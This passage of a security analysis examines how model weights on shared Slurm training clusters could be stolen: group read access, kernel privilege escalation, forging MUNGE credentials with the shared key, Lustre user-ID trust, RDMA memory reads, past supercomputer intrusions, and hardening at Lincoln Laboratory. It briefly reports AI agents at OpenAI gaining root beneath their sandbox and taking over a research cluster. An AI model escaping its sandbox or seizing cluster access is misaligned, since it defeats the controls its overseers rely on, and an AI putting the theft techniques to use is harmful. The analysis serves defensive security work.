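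xAI's *Sr. ML Infrastructure Engineer* (2026), a job posting from July, lists experience with Slurm as an advantage but not a requirement. The job is to build the systems that recommend posts on the social network X, so the posting is no evidence about how the company trains Grok.

Mistral, a French developer, is the most likely of the five to use Slurm today. Mistral AI's job advertisement *Systems Engineer, HPC*, online in May 2026, requires experience with job schedulers, giving Slurm as the example, and lists Kubernetes as only nice to have. The engineer will therefore probably look after a Slurm cluster. Lockwood draws the same conclusion from other Mistral advertisements. Neither source establishes which scheduler Mistral uses for its largest runs, which could be on a different system, as Meta's were.

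### Why developers choose Slurm

The strongest technical reason for using a batch scheduler is that training needs all its processes at once. A developer splits a large model across thousands of GPUs, which repeatedly calculate and exchange results. If one process is missing, the others must wait. Slurm reserves all the machines a job needs and starts its processes together. One failed process can force the whole job to restart, so Slurm at Meta automatically removes faulty machines and requeues the job. Lockwood considers Slurm well suited to training but poorly suited to inference, the serving of a finished model, where requests arrive separately. Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, uses Slurm for training and Kubernetes for inference.

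Where a scheduler places a job matters because the network is faster between some GPUs than others. On Meta's RSC-1, a rack holds two servers of eight GPUs each, and ten racks form a pod. Traffic between pods passes through another layer of switches, so Slurm tries to place the parts of a job close together. The cluster that trained the largest Llama 3 model had much bigger pods of 3,072 GPUs each, but the links between them had only about a seventh of the capacity needed for every GPU to communicate at full speed. A scheduler that ignored these differences would waste a lot of expensive hardware. MAST also takes the layout into account, and Anthropic's engineers extend Kubernetes to do the same, so Slurm's advantage is mostly that the feature already exists.

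Familiarity probably matters as much as either. Kokolis and colleagues write that Meta prioritized ease of use and simplicity, and that mature software helped it get the clusters running in a year and a half. Researchers receive the GPUs they ask for "with no strings attached" and don't have to deal with virtualization. People also take their habits to new companies. Lockwood traces Mistral's use of Slurm to its founders' time at Meta, and Anthropic's use of Kubernetes to its roots in OpenAI.

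GPU cloud companies, which rent out machines for training, now offer Slurm to customers who are used to it. CoreWeave runs its cloud on Kubernetes but developed SUNK, short for Slurm on Kubernetes, for AI customers who would rather submit jobs through Slurm. Nebius offers a similar product called Soperator. The customer's researchers use Slurm while Kubernetes manages the machines, so a developer that keeps secret weights on such a service has to worry about the security of both.

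None of these reasons concerns security, and some of them work against it. Avoiding virtualization spares researchers a nuisance, but it also removes a barrier between a user's program and the machine it runs on. There is also little sign that OpenAI or Anthropic chose Kubernetes to keep researchers away from the weights. Their advertisements emphasize scale, speed and reliability.

### NVIDIA buys Slurm's maintainer

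In December 2025 NVIDIA, the leading maker of GPUs for AI, announced that it had bought SchedMD, the developer of Slurm. It promised to keep Slurm open-source and to keep supporting other companies' hardware. SchedMD had several hundred customers, including government agencies, banks and healthcare organisations, according to Techzine's *Nvidia acquires SchedMD, developer of workload manager Slurm*. NVIDIA has also taken over SchedMD's support business, and its *Support Services for Slurm and Slinky* offers help with Slurm and with Slinky, SchedMD's software for combining Slurm with Kubernetes.

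In its announcement, NVIDIA calls Slurm part of the critical infrastructure for generative AI and says that developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models) use it for training and inference. As the buyer, NVIDIA has reason to praise Slurm, and its statement does not establish that any particular frontier model was trained on it. NVIDIA also cites Slurm's popularity on the TOP500 list, but that list is a poor guide to frontier AI because new AI data centres can be far larger than the machines on it, as Guo and Tomlinson observe.

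The purchase suggests that Slurm will have a well-funded maintainer with a commercial interest in AI clusters. A developer that wants stronger protection between users may find NVIDIA more receptive than a small company with mostly scientific customers would have been, though NVIDIA has not promised to provide it. Because Slurm is open source, developers can also make the changes themselves.

### Published and secret weights

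The best-documented users of Slurm for training tend to be companies that publish their weights. Guo and Tomlinson give Meta's Llama as an example of an open model. A company that intends to publish a model loses much less from a leak than OpenAI or Anthropic would from the theft of a secret flagship model. In this respect, it is more like the Austrian humanities cluster with its open-weight models.

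Five companies are too few to show that developers with secrets moved to Kubernetes because of those secrets, and the founders' habits explain the pattern at least as well. But the pattern does limit what Meta's experience can prove. Meta could tolerate a leak of the models it trained using Slurm, so its large training runs are evidence that Slurm works at scale but hardly any evidence that it protects secrets.

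Even a developer that releases its weights has weights to protect. Before the release date, a thief could give a competitor an early copy, and the developer may still decide not to release the model. The developer also publishes only part of what is on its cluster. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI releases Grok-1, the largest open-source mixture-of-experts model to date* reports that xAI published the Grok-1 base model as it stood in October 2023, at the end of pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. The release came months afterwards and did not include the later tuning that turns a base model into a product. The Decoder adds that such a base model is likely to have weaker safety behaviour, or none. A thief who takes an unfinished checkpoint may similarly get a model that its developer has not yet trained to refuse dangerous requests.

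The main difference is how long the weights must stay secret. If a company plans to publish its weights in six months, an egress limit (a cap on how fast data can leave a protected network) that delays a thief by a year is enough. A company that never publishes needs protection for as long as the model remains valuable or dangerous. Many clusters will hold both kinds of checkpoint, and Slurm's partitions will not keep them apart because partitions do not control access to files.

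## How far can one hostile or stolen account reach?

Suppose several research teams share a conventional Slurm cluster that holds a secret model. Every node mounts the same parallel file system, and MUNGE handles authentication. The model's checkpoints are on that file system with everyone else's files. An attacker controls one account with no administrative rights. If that account can already read the checkpoints, the attacker doesn't need to bypass any security controls. Otherwise, the usual next step is to become root on one of the nodes.

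### An account that can already read the checkpoints

The researcher with user ID 5012 owns her checkpoints, but colleagues also need them to test the model, fine-tune it or restart training while she is away. The convenient solution is a project group whose members can all read the files, which also lets every account in the group copy the model.

The theft would look like ordinary work. The attacker submits a job that copies the latest checkpoint, and the operating system allows it because the account is in the group with read access. The attacker then fetches the copy through a data transfer node. According to Guo and colleagues, these nodes often have no pass-through firewall, because firewalls slow large transfers. Over a link of 100 gigabits per second, 1 terabyte takes 80 seconds at full speed and about 13 minutes at a tenth of that speed. Unless the developer limits what leaves the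 cluster, the attacker may well finish before anybody looks at a log.

A thief who doesn't know where the checkpoints are will find them fairly easily on a shared cluster, because a directory that gains a terabyte every few hours is conspicuous. Guo and colleagues warn that file names, sizes and creation dates can themselves leak sensitive information.

Encrypting the storage would not stop this attacker, even with a separate key for each group, because the account belongs to the right group.

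Even an account outside the group may obtain some weights. When a job ends, it can leave data in a node's memory and GPUs, and the next job on that node may belong to someone else. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend resetting the GPUs between jobs. The data left on one node would usually contain only a fragment of a large model, so it would be much less valuable to an attacker than a checkpoint.

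### From an ordinary account to root

A local privilege escalation is a flaw that lets someone who can already run programs on a machine become root there. A research cluster runs its users' own unvetted programs, so anyone with an account can try to exploit one.

An unusual number of these flaws became public in the spring and summer of 2026. On 30 April EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, published *CRITICAL risk Linux kernel vulnerability* (2026) about a flaw called Copy Fail. It asked members to act urgently on machines open to ordinary users, such as compute nodes. EGI warned of another easy way to become root on 8 May and a third on 13 May, when some Linux distributions did not yet have a corrected kernel. On 15 May it reported a flaw that let any user read confidential files, including the private keys a machine uses to prove its identity. It issued three more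 critical warnings by 7 July. One, on 10 June, covered a flaw in the kernel's network filtering (EGI, 2026). *Linux kernel DirtyClone vulnerability* (EGI, 2026) described another way for ordinary users to become root. The last, *Linux kernel "Januscape" vulnerability* (EGI, 2026), described a flaw that let a virtual machine compromise the physical machine beneath it.

Copy Fail had been in Linux since 2017. The Linux security team received a report on 23 March, developers committed a fix on 1 April, and the public announcement came on 29 April, according to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*. A working exploit was online within a day. CERT-EU (2026), the security team for the EU's institutions, reports that no Linux distribution had shipped a corrected kernel at the time of the announcement. Until one did, even a diligent administrator had only a temporary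 workaround for protection.

These warnings show that operators can't safely assume ordinary users will stay limited to ordinary privileges, though they don't show that anyone used the flaws against a frontier developer. A long training run makes the problem worse. Installing a new kernel normally means rebooting the node, and interrupting the run is expensive, so the developer has a reason to wait. In its June notice, EGI was still urging sites that had relied on workarounds since the spring to update and reboot.

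AI is also making the flaws easier to find. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* credits the discovery to Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, with help from AI analysis. The agents that gained root beneath their sandbox at OpenAI in July had no human expert guiding them. An attacker using a researcher's account, who once could only have read her files, may now have a reasonable chance of getting beyond them.

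### What root on one node gives access to

An attacker with root on a node can read the memory of every program running there and every file those programs can open. If the node is running a job that has the model weights loaded, that includes part of the model and probably the checkpoint from which the job would resume. But the node doesn't have to be running such a job for the attacker to reach the weights, because of how shared storage decides who may read a file.

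Lustre, a widely used parallel file system, is a good example. Gouge (2015), in *Integrating Lustre with User Security Administration*, explains that users never log in to the storage servers. When a program asks for a file, the Lustre software on the node sends the user's ID number to a server, which checks it against the file's permissions. Guo and colleagues say that the nodes' operating systems enforce access on most such systems. In Lustre the server makes the check, but it has to rely on the ID number the node sends, and someone with root access to the node can choose that number.

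An attacker with root may not even need to impersonate a particular user. According to the Lustre Wiki's *Setting up Lustre Security*, root on any node can read, change or delete any file unless the administrators have turned on root squash, which makes the storage treat root as a user with no special rights. Even with root squash on, root can switch to user 5012 and request the files as that user. Red Hat's *File Permissions* warns that in NFS, an older network file system that also relies on user numbers, root on a client machine can access any user's files by switching accounts.

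Lustre can instead require each user to present credentials from Kerberos, a central login service. An attacker with root on a node where 5012 has never logged in would then have none of her credentials to use. Few clusters can have relied on this, however. In *Lustre Kerberos Update* (Buisson 2023), a Lustre developer recalls that the Kerberos code barely compiled before its latest revival and crashed when anyone enabled it. Without authentication, he adds, a machine needs only a connection to the internal network and a couple of names to mount the file system. Guo and colleagues warn that such a rogue machine can also forge traffic on the fast network and may gain privileges elsewhere in the cluster.

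Cloud providers make similar assumptions. Google Cloud's *IP-based access control* describes the access checks on its managed Lustre service as best effort and tells customers not to treat them as a security guarantee. It advises them to let only trusted machines reach the storage. This helps keep outsiders away but offers little protection once an attacker has root on a trusted machine.

### The key that every node holds

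The scheduler has a similar weakness, which is easiest to see in MUNGE. A user logs in once, on the login node, but programs on many other machines then have to identify who is making each request. According to MUNGE's overview, a program making a request gets a credential containing the user's ID number from the MUNGE service on its own machine. The service encrypts the credential with the cluster's shared key and adds a code that nobody can compute without that key. The MUNGE service on the receiving machine uses the same key to check the code and recover the ID number.

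Administrators following MUNGE's installation guide copy the key to every host. File permissions reserve the key for the service, so ordinary users can't read it, but root can. The key is symmetric, so the same secret is used to check credentials and to make them. A compute node needs the key to check that a request to start a job is genuine, so it also holds everything needed to forge such a request in anyone's name.

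Suppose the attacker has root on a node that has never run a job for user 5012. With the key, he can create a credential bearing her ID and submit a job as her. Slurm runs the job under her ID on another node, where it can read her checkpoints as her own jobs do. He doesn't need her password or physical security key. Root squash doesn't stop him, because the request reaches the storage under her ID. The accounting database also records the job as hers, which would mislead investigators.

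MUNGE credentials expire after five minutes by default, and each copy of the service rejects a credential it has already decoded. Both measures help against an attacker who intercepts a credential, but not against one who can create unlimited new ones.

Root also has a user number, so an attacker can forge requests from root. Whether Slurm will then run programs as root on other nodes depends on its configuration. This is one way that root on a single compute node can become root everywhere, as Guo and colleagues warn. They trace the danger to the authority that the parts of a cluster delegate to one another. The scheduler, for example, acts for users on machines where they never logged in. Another possible route is the system image that some clusters send to every node at startup. If the image contains login keys, one node may hold keys that work on every other node.

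### The MUNGE flaw of February 2026

A flaw in MUNGE versions 0.5 to 0.5.17 let an attacker get the key without first becoming root. MUNGE's maintainer announced it on 10 February 2026, and version 0.5.18 fixes it. Someone with local access could make the MUNGE service leak secret key material from its memory (Dunlap, 2026, *CVE-2026-25506*). According to NIST's *CVE-2026-25506 Detail*, the attacker could then impersonate any user, including root, to services that rely on MUNGE.

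Titouan Lazard of the security company LEXFO had found the flaw during an audit, and Dunlap knew of no attacks using it. The difficulty of the attack helped keep the severity score down to 7.7 out of 10. EGI's *CRITICAL Risk MUNGE buffer overflow vulnerability* (2026) nevertheless put the flaw in the highest risk category, because a demonstration exploit already existed and most Slurm installations depend on MUNGE. EGI gave its members until 1 April to patch or face possible suspension.

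Slurm's developers took the flaw just as seriously. Wickberg (2026), who directs work on Slurm at SchedMD's new owner, NVIDIA, told administrators in *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)* to treat it as if it were a local-root exploit. The fix was easy to install, and several administrators replied that they had done so without interrupting any jobs.

Dunlap and Wickberg disagreed about whether sites should replace the old key. The patch stops further leaks, but a key that someone has already copied still works. An advisory circulated by Aix-Marseille Université warns that the thief could use it to forge credentials. Dunlap therefore told sites to schedule maintenance and replace their keys, and OSG (2026), an American consortium for research computing, recommended the same as a precaution. Wickberg advised against replacing the key if a site had patched promptly, because it can't be replaced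 safely while the cluster is running.

Wickberg's advice seems reasonable for a university with no sign of an intruder. A developer with secret weights should probably follow Dunlap's, because it can't easily rule out that someone copied the key before the patch, and being wrong would do much more harm than losing a day of computing. During a large training run, though, the developer would face considerable pressure to put off the maintenance.

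The flaw did not affect clusters that use auth/slurm, Slurm's own authentication, available since version 23.11. But auth/slurm also requires a symmetric key shared by every machine, so these clusters are still exposed to anyone with root on a node. One advantage of auth/slurm is that, since version 24.05, administrators can give keys an expiry date and replace them without restarting the whole cluster at once, which can limit how long a stolen key works.

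### Reading memory across the network

RDMA is another way to reach one node from another. A program shares part of its memory with other machines by registering it with the network card and receiving a key for it. According to the 2025 paper *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload*, anyone with a valid key and the right address can then read or write that memory. The processor takes no part in the transfer, and the system doesn't otherwise check who is making the request. The paper describes this as suitable for trusted high-performance clusters but risky in public clouds, where a tenant with one leaked key could copy another tenant's data at high speed without detection.

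*RoCE BALBOA* (2025), which presents a design for programmable network cards, reaches much the same judgement about RDMA over Ethernet. The standard protocol has no direct support for encryption, and earlier researchers showed that existing connections are simple to hijack. Both papers propose hardware to deal with these problems, so they have some reason to emphasize them. But their account fits NIST's warning that RDMA bypasses the kernel's protections. Guo and colleagues add that the speed and complexity of these networks make suspicious activity hard to detect.

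If the researcher's 64-node job divides the model evenly among its nodes, each node holds about 1.6% of the weights. RAND assumes that a thief needs at least a tenth of the file, so the attacker would have to collect data from seven nodes. The processes in a training job normally exchange memory keys, so an attacker with root on one node may already have access to some of the memory on others, though only to the areas that the program registered.

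An ordinary checkpoint is a much easier target because it contains the whole model in one place. RDMA matters more once a developer has locked down the files, because the running job still has to keep the weights in memory.

### One node among ten thousand

If one compromised node can be enough, the risk grows with the number of nodes. The largest systems have tens of thousands, according to Guo and colleagues. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 nodes, each with an independent 0.01% chance per year of being compromised. The 0.01% is illustrative, since nobody has published a measured rate for frontier clusters.

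Each node has a 0.9999 chance of getting through the year without being compromised. The chance that all 10,000 do is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one is compromised is about 63%. In general, if each of N nodes has a yearly chance p of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Nodes | Chance that at least one falls in a year |
|---|---|
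| 64 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

The chance would be about 4% for a two-week run on all 10,000 nodes. If the nodes are independent, security that is excellent for each machine can therefore be poor for the cluster.

Administrators manage the nodes' software centrally, so every node tends to have the same kernel and MUNGE versions. On the day Copy Fail became public, an attacker who could use it on one node could probably have used it on any other node that accepted jobs from the same account.

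Shared flaws change the result in two opposing ways. If each node still has a 0.01% chance of being compromised, but all 10,000 are always compromised together, the chance that at least one is compromised is also 0.01%, although the attacker then gets every machine. For a fixed chance per node, shared flaws therefore make the 63% too high. But they also make it much harder to believe that the chance per node is only 0.01%, given that EGI issued seven critical kernel warnings in ten weeks.

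A better model treats shared flaws and separate compromises as different risks. Let s be the yearly chance that a hostile account is active on the cluster while a shared flaw is open. If the two risks are independent, the chance of losing at least one node is 1 − (1 − s)(1 − p)^N. Suppose s is 10% and separate compromises are a hundred times rarer than in the original example, so that they alone would produce a 1% chance. The total is then about 11%, and doubling the number of nodes raises it only to about 12%.

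These figures are also invented, but they suggest that a developer should worry less about the number of machines than about how many accounts can run code on them and how long flaws stay unpatched. If each of a thousand accounts has an independent 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, there is a 63% chance that at least one will be. Independence is doubtful for AI agents, because a thousand agents running the same model may all misbehave for the same reason.

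### Which of these paths come from settings?

NIST qualifies its warning about root with "depending on configuration". A centre can close some of these paths by changing its settings, but others exist because Slurm or the training job needs them.

| Path to the weights | What settings can change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A group member reads a checkpoint | Who belongs to the group | The account that resumes training must be able to read it |
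| Root on a node reads shared storage | Whether root has special rights, and whether users need their own credentials | Root can use the credentials of anyone working on that node |
| Root takes the authentication key | How often the key changes | Every node needs the key, which can sign for any user |
| Root reads other nodes' memory | Which nodes can reach one another | Parts of the same job need access to each other's memory |

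The shared key is part of Slurm's design, but a batch scheduler could instead use public-key signatures, for example, which let a node check a request without being able to forge one. Slurm can already accept logins this way, using a token that an outside system signs for each user. But SchedMD's *JSON Web Tokens (JWT) Authentication* explains that once a job is inside Slurm, it runs with all the trust the cluster places in that user, and everything afterwards relies on MUNGE or auth/slurm. A stronger login therefore makes accounts harder to steal but doesn't limit what someone with root on a compute node can do.

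Replacing the key system would still leave the weights exposed on the machines that train the model. On an ordinary node, root can read whatever the training program has in memory, whichever scheduler started the program. A developer can keep other people's jobs off those nodes and reduce the number of accounts that can reach them, but root on those nodes could still read the weights.

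## What do past intrusions into shared clusters show?

Attackers have broken into clusters built for cooperative users many times, mostly with stolen logins. The largest known intrusion in recent years was in May 2020, when intruders got into research supercomputers across Europe.

### May 2020

On 11 May the University of Edinburgh closed ARCHER, then the UK's national supercomputer, to its users because the supplier, Cray/HPE, had found traces of an exploit that another site had warned it about (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020, *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report*). In Germany, bwHPC told users in the state of Baden-Württemberg that five systems were unavailable (*IT security incident*). The Leibniz centre near Munich disconnected its affected machines from the outside world, according to Duo's *Attacks knock supercomputing sites offline*. SecurityWeek's *Crypto-Mining Campaign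 Hits European Supercomputers* also lists Jülich, Dresden and the Swiss national centre among the affected sites, and mentions targets in Poland, Spain and China.

The intruders moved between centres with researchers' own credentials. Researchers usually log in through Secure Shell (SSH), a program for working on a remote machine over an encrypted connection. Many use a pair of keys instead of a password. The cluster holds the public key, and the user keeps the private one. Leaving a private key on one cluster makes it convenient to log in to the next, but anyone with root on the first cluster can then copy it. *Securely accessing remote Linux machines* (Furnass, 2020) describes attackers who obtained the keys of researchers with several accounts and used them to move from cluster to cluster.

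Davenport (2026), in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, recalls leading the response at the University of Bath, whose cluster, Balena, had 400 users. British researchers often have accounts at several centres, because they start on a small university machine and work up to regional and national ones, and heavy users collect accounts wherever they can. SSH keeps files listing the machines each user has visited and often the settings for reaching them. Davenport calls these files "the answer to a villain's prayer". A centre can't check whether a user has protected their private key with a passphrase, or even which machines the key is on. Each centre therefore relied on the security of every other centre its users had visited.

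On the evening of 12 May, Bath's staff saw no sign that anyone had gained root on Balena. By the next afternoon they believed someone had compromised the machine, and they took it offline. They found evidence that the intruders had done preparatory work, but nothing to show whether they had stolen anything. Staff never learned how the intruders had become root. Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto-Miners Take Out Supercomputers Working on #COVID19* relayed a claim that the attackers were exploiting a known Linux flaw. But Davenport thinks the flaw was probably new at the time, and wrote in June 2026 that the community outside classified circles still didn't know what it was.

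The motive is unclear too. EGI's security team described two incidents, which may or may not be connected, in which attackers used machines to mine the cryptocurrency Monero or relay traffic. On 20 May EGI (2020) said that mining malware had affected the victims "in some instances", and that it had no evidence of intrusions at its own federation's centres. The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020) reports that the University of Edinburgh denied any link between the ARCHER incident and mining. Davenport suspects that the mining was camouflage. Mining probably was the aim at some sites, but nobody has shown publicly what the intruders wanted at Edinburgh or Bath.

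SecurityWeek (2020) reported that ARCHER's operators let running and queued jobs continue after disabling logins during the incident. This saved researchers' work, but the scheduler would also have run any job the intruder had queued under a stolen account.

### Recovery

Prout and colleagues call the May 2020 intrusions the most egregious breach of shared clusters and say the outages lasted "hours and perhaps days". The centres' own records show longer outages, with ARCHER offline for ten days and Balena for nine. According to KIT (2020), the university that runs them, two clusters in Karlsruhe came back after about a month, and at first users could not log in with SSH keys.

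Centres with no known intruder also faced disruption. HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) records that the operators of Isambard, a regional British machine, took it offline although they had no evidence of access. VSC's *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020) reports that the Flemish centres found nothing abnormal but still revoked every user's existing keys. At ARCHER, every user had to set a new password and upload a new key, and self-service account requests rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May.

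ARCHER now required both a password and a key. Karlsruhe went further and by August had introduced one-time codes, which users had to enter up to once an hour. An automated program could log in without a code if its key allowed only a single command that the operations team had approved. That is a sensible compromise for a script that fetches results every night, but it wouldn't suit an AI agent doing research, because the agent works unattended and needs to run commands that nobody has approved in advance.

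### The same method since 2003

European centres had seen this kind of attack before. *Our Current Threat Environment* (Nixon, 2013) describes a series of intrusions between 2003 and 2005 that reached more than 1,000 sites in 18 months, including universities, supercomputers and military systems. The intruder would log in with a stolen account, become root, replace the SSH program with one that recorded passwords, and use those passwords to enter the next site. A Swedish court convicted a 16-year-old of six of the break-ins.

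Changing passwords did not always keep intruders out. *Yet another intrusion* (Nixon, 2004) reports that in June 2004 an intruder got back into Sweden's National Supercomputer Centre through an account whose new password had already been stolen. The centre disconnected from every other network while staff examined each machine.

Singer's *tempting fate* gives the fullest account, from the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The intruder got in there in spring 2004 with a password captured at a collaborating site. He gained root access on eight of several hundred machines, probably through flaws that the staff had already patched on at least the first two. They had not rebooted those machines, so the patches had not taken effect. The centre later decided to prioritise reboots over uptime.

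In 2026 the Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH) made a similar choice before anyone had broken in. After another serious Linux flaw became public, it shut down many of its ordinary nodes and all its GPU nodes until it could patch them (TUHH, *HPC Partially/Fully Shut Down*, 2026).

Shared storage was San Diego's worst weakness. One wrong setting let a user without root access connect to a file server and read or change files by impersonating any other user. Root squash was on, but it blocked only the impersonation of root. The intruder copied Singer's email inbox, and the centre didn't find out until another university came across the copy. It then took several more weeks to work out how he had done it. He could have copied a model checkpoint on the same server just as easily.

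In a more reassuring public statement on 8 April 2004, SDSC (2004) said that it had quickly detected the intruder's activity in each case and had reinstalled the affected systems. But the stolen inbox contained messages from a couple of weeks after the clean-up. The centre was probably honest about what it knew, but victims' early statements are a poor guide to what intruders have taken.

The same wave of intrusions led to the theft of source code from Cisco, the maker of network equipment. A *New York Times* article of May 2005, preserved on the ISN mailing list as *Internet Attack Called Broad and Long Lasting by Investigators*, recounts how security staff at American supercomputing laboratories were watching the intruder when he captured passwords to Cisco's computers. They warned the company, but he took some of its source code before it could respond, and part of the code then appeared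 on a Russian website. The intruder could reach Cisco's code without any laboratory holding it, because someone's password for Cisco passed through a machine he controlled.

In 2011 an intruder became root on a login node of Titan, a cluster at the University of Oslo. He took the second login node less than three hours later and a third machine three weeks after that. Investigators traced him to the account of a researcher at a European astrophysics facility, where many machines were also compromised. Nixon estimated in 2013 that stolen or weak SSH credentials caused 90% of incidents in his community. He added that intruders almost always became root by exploiting flaws that already had a patch or by using a stolen root password.

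### Ray and the trusted network

Ray, a framework for running AI programs across many machines, was designed on the assumption that strangers could not reach the cluster, so by default it ran any job sent to it without requiring a login. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had spent months abusing Ray clusters that their operators had left open to the internet. Much of the abuse was cryptocurrency mining, but the same access exposed passwords, keys and models. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that this was a vulnerability. It said that Ray is meant to run the code it receives, and that it had told operators in the documentation to keep Ray inside a trusted network. In November 2025 Oligo reported a renewed campaign in which attackers used hijacked clusters to attack others.

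Anyscale described its design accurately, and an operator who followed the documentation would have avoided these attacks. But that advice doesn't help against an attacker already inside the network, such as an insider or a misbehaving AI agent. Slurm at least checks which user is submitting a job.

### Intrusions in 2026

In November 2026 intruders got into Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that was once the fastest in the world, and the research institute RIKEN shut it down. *Japan Shuts Down Fugaku Supercomputer After Cyberattack* (Jungco, 2026) reports that they came in through a public dashboard, so they did not need a researcher's login. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件* that the incident involved 430 keys for connecting to outside systems, and that RIKEN found traces of access to the personal details of 4,222 users.

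Kyoto University had learned from earlier intrusions. On the day news of the Fugaku intrusion broke, it decided to turn on multi-factor login so that nobody could use keys from Fugaku to enter its own supercomputer, according to 凤凰网's *日本顶级超算“富岳”遭入侵，4597人信息或遭泄露* (2026). RIKEN, meanwhile, still did not know what had left its network, according to Udinmwen's *Hackers infiltrate Japan's former world-leading Fugaku supercomputer* (2026).

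South Africa's Lengau supercomputer suffered a breach in late May. The responsible minister blamed weaknesses in an ageing system, parts of which the original vendors no longer fully support (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Cause of breach on SA’s supercomputer revealed*).

An intrusion at South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju came closer to a frontier developer's situation, because the center runs AI workloads for about 200 institutions and companies. *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) relays a notice of 6 December from the operator, NHN Cloud. The attacker used a flaw in Nvidia's GPU drivers to break into a container, then reached customers' servers and the hypervisors beneath them (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones). NHN Cloud has not confirmed any leak of personal data. The attacker reportedly got in through a GPU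 driver, which a training cluster needs whatever scheduler it uses.

The largest alleged theft was from China's National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, which serves more than 6,000 clients. Yee's *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers* reports that someone offered more than 10 petabytes of the center's data for sale in February 2026, including apparent military secrets. The seller claimed to have entered through a compromised remote-access service and spent about six months copying the data. CNN could not verify this, but several experts who saw samples thought they were genuine.

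If the claim is true, the thief removed about 55 terabytes a day on average. At that rate, removing a 1-terabyte model would take 26 minutes. One of the experts, Dakota Cary, explained that spreading the data over many servers made a large outflow less likely to be noticed. An alarm that checks each connection separately could therefore miss such a theft.

### How much this says about weights

These cases are strong evidence against assuming that anyone with a valid login is a cooperative user. That assumption failed in 2004, 2011 and 2020, in several countries, and some of the attackers were teenagers using old techniques. If they could use one researcher's account to gain control of a cluster, a criminal group or an intelligence service could presumably do the same on a cluster with similar defences.

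The academic record probably overstates how often outsiders would get hold of a frontier developer's accounts, because the developer's defences should be better. RIKEN concedes that security spending is small compared with Fugaku's other running costs, and a company with valuable secrets can afford much more. The company's users mostly work for one employer, so fewer of them should have login keys stored at other institutions. Requiring physical security keys at login would also have stopped much of the movement between clusters in 2020. However, the academic record contains hardly anything about insiders, and the agents that took over an OpenAI research cluster in July 2026 didn't need a stolen account to begin.

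The record is less informative about targeted theft because most of the known attackers wanted computing power, a foothold or attention. These attackers are also the easiest to notice, since mining keeps processors busy and San Diego's intruder sent insulting messages to everyone at the centre. Some quieter intrusions remain unexplained. DatacenterDynamics' *Security researchers discover malware targeting supercomputers* describes Kobalos, malware that stole credentials and let its operators read any file on a research cluster. It did no mining, and ESET, which discovered it, could not determine what the operators wanted.

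Nobody is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights through a batch scheduler. How reassuring this is depends on how likely such a theft would be to become public. If someone initially thinks there is a 10% chance that it has happened, and that the public would have heard of 90% of such thefts, the absence of known cases should lower their estimate to about 1%. If the public would have heard of only 20%, the estimate should fall only to about 8%.

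The lower figure for disclosure seems closer to the truth. Bath could not tell whether its intruders had taken anything, and San Diego learned of its stolen email from another university. The alleged Tianjin theft became public because the thief wanted to sell the data, while a state or competitor that wanted to use a model would keep quiet. A developer that discovered the loss would also have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Few clusters held weights worth stealing before the past several years, so there has also been little time for a case to emerge.

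## How much does hardening a batch scheduler fix?

Many of the known intruders started with one researcher's login and then found few barriers inside the cluster. A centre can add barriers there without replacing Slurm. MIT Lincoln Laboratory has done so across its whole system and published the details, so it is a good test of how far hardening can go.

Prout and colleagues, who run the system, first considered improving the programs that run on it, but rejected this partly because nobody can maintain a secure version of every outside package. They report in their slides that the laboratory had also offered users cryptographic tools, which very few people adopted. Prout and colleagues therefore built the separation into the system itself, so users don't need to change their programs and can't turn the separation off.

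### How Lincoln Laboratory separates its users

The list of running programs on a Linux machine includes the commands that started them, which may contain file names, project names or passwords. Lincoln uses the Linux setting hidepid to let users see only their own processes. Support staff sometimes need to find out whose job is overloading a machine, so approved staff can lift the restriction for their own session without becoming full administrators.

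In November 2020, a Slurm flaw that this setting guards against became public as CVE-2020-27746. It affected people who ran graphical programs on a compute node and viewed the windows through X11, a system for displaying programs across a network. X11 uses a secret called a cookie to decide who may connect to a session. Kaplan (2020) explained in Red Hat's bug tracker that Slurm could briefly expose this cookie while setting up the connection. An attacker watching the node's process information at that moment could steal the cookie and perhaps connect to the victim's session. On Lincoln's machines, the setting already hid this information from other users, so the laboratory had effectively blocked the attack before anyone announced the flaw.

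This was a fairly small success, since the flaw affected only jobs that had asked for X11, and Ubuntu's *CVE-2020-27746* gives it a low severity score of 3.7 out of 10. Still, it is a good argument for general restrictions, because Lincoln's administrators didn't have to know about the flaw to be safe from it. The same setting, which hides processes, would not have stopped the more serious MUNGE flaw of February 2026, because every user has to be able to contact the MUNGE service to submit a job.

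Slurm's own displays can reveal much the same information as the process list, including the name, command and working directory of everyone's jobs. A working directory could show a thief where the checkpoints are. Lincoln uses Slurm's PrivateData option to hide each user's jobs, usage and accounting records from other users.

The laboratory also stopped putting different users' jobs on the same compute node. Slurm can reserve a whole node for a single job, but this wastes a lot of capacity when somebody runs thousands of small jobs. Lincoln instead reserves the node for a single user, whose other jobs can fill the remaining space. This improves reliability, because a program that runs out of memory can crash the node and every job on it. It also keeps a hostile program from running on the same node as another user's job.

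A module called pam_slurm lets users log in only to compute nodes where they have a job running, so someone with a stolen account can't move freely between nodes. Login nodes, data transfer nodes and some interactive debugging nodes still have many users at once, so Lincoln hides users' processes from one another on every node.

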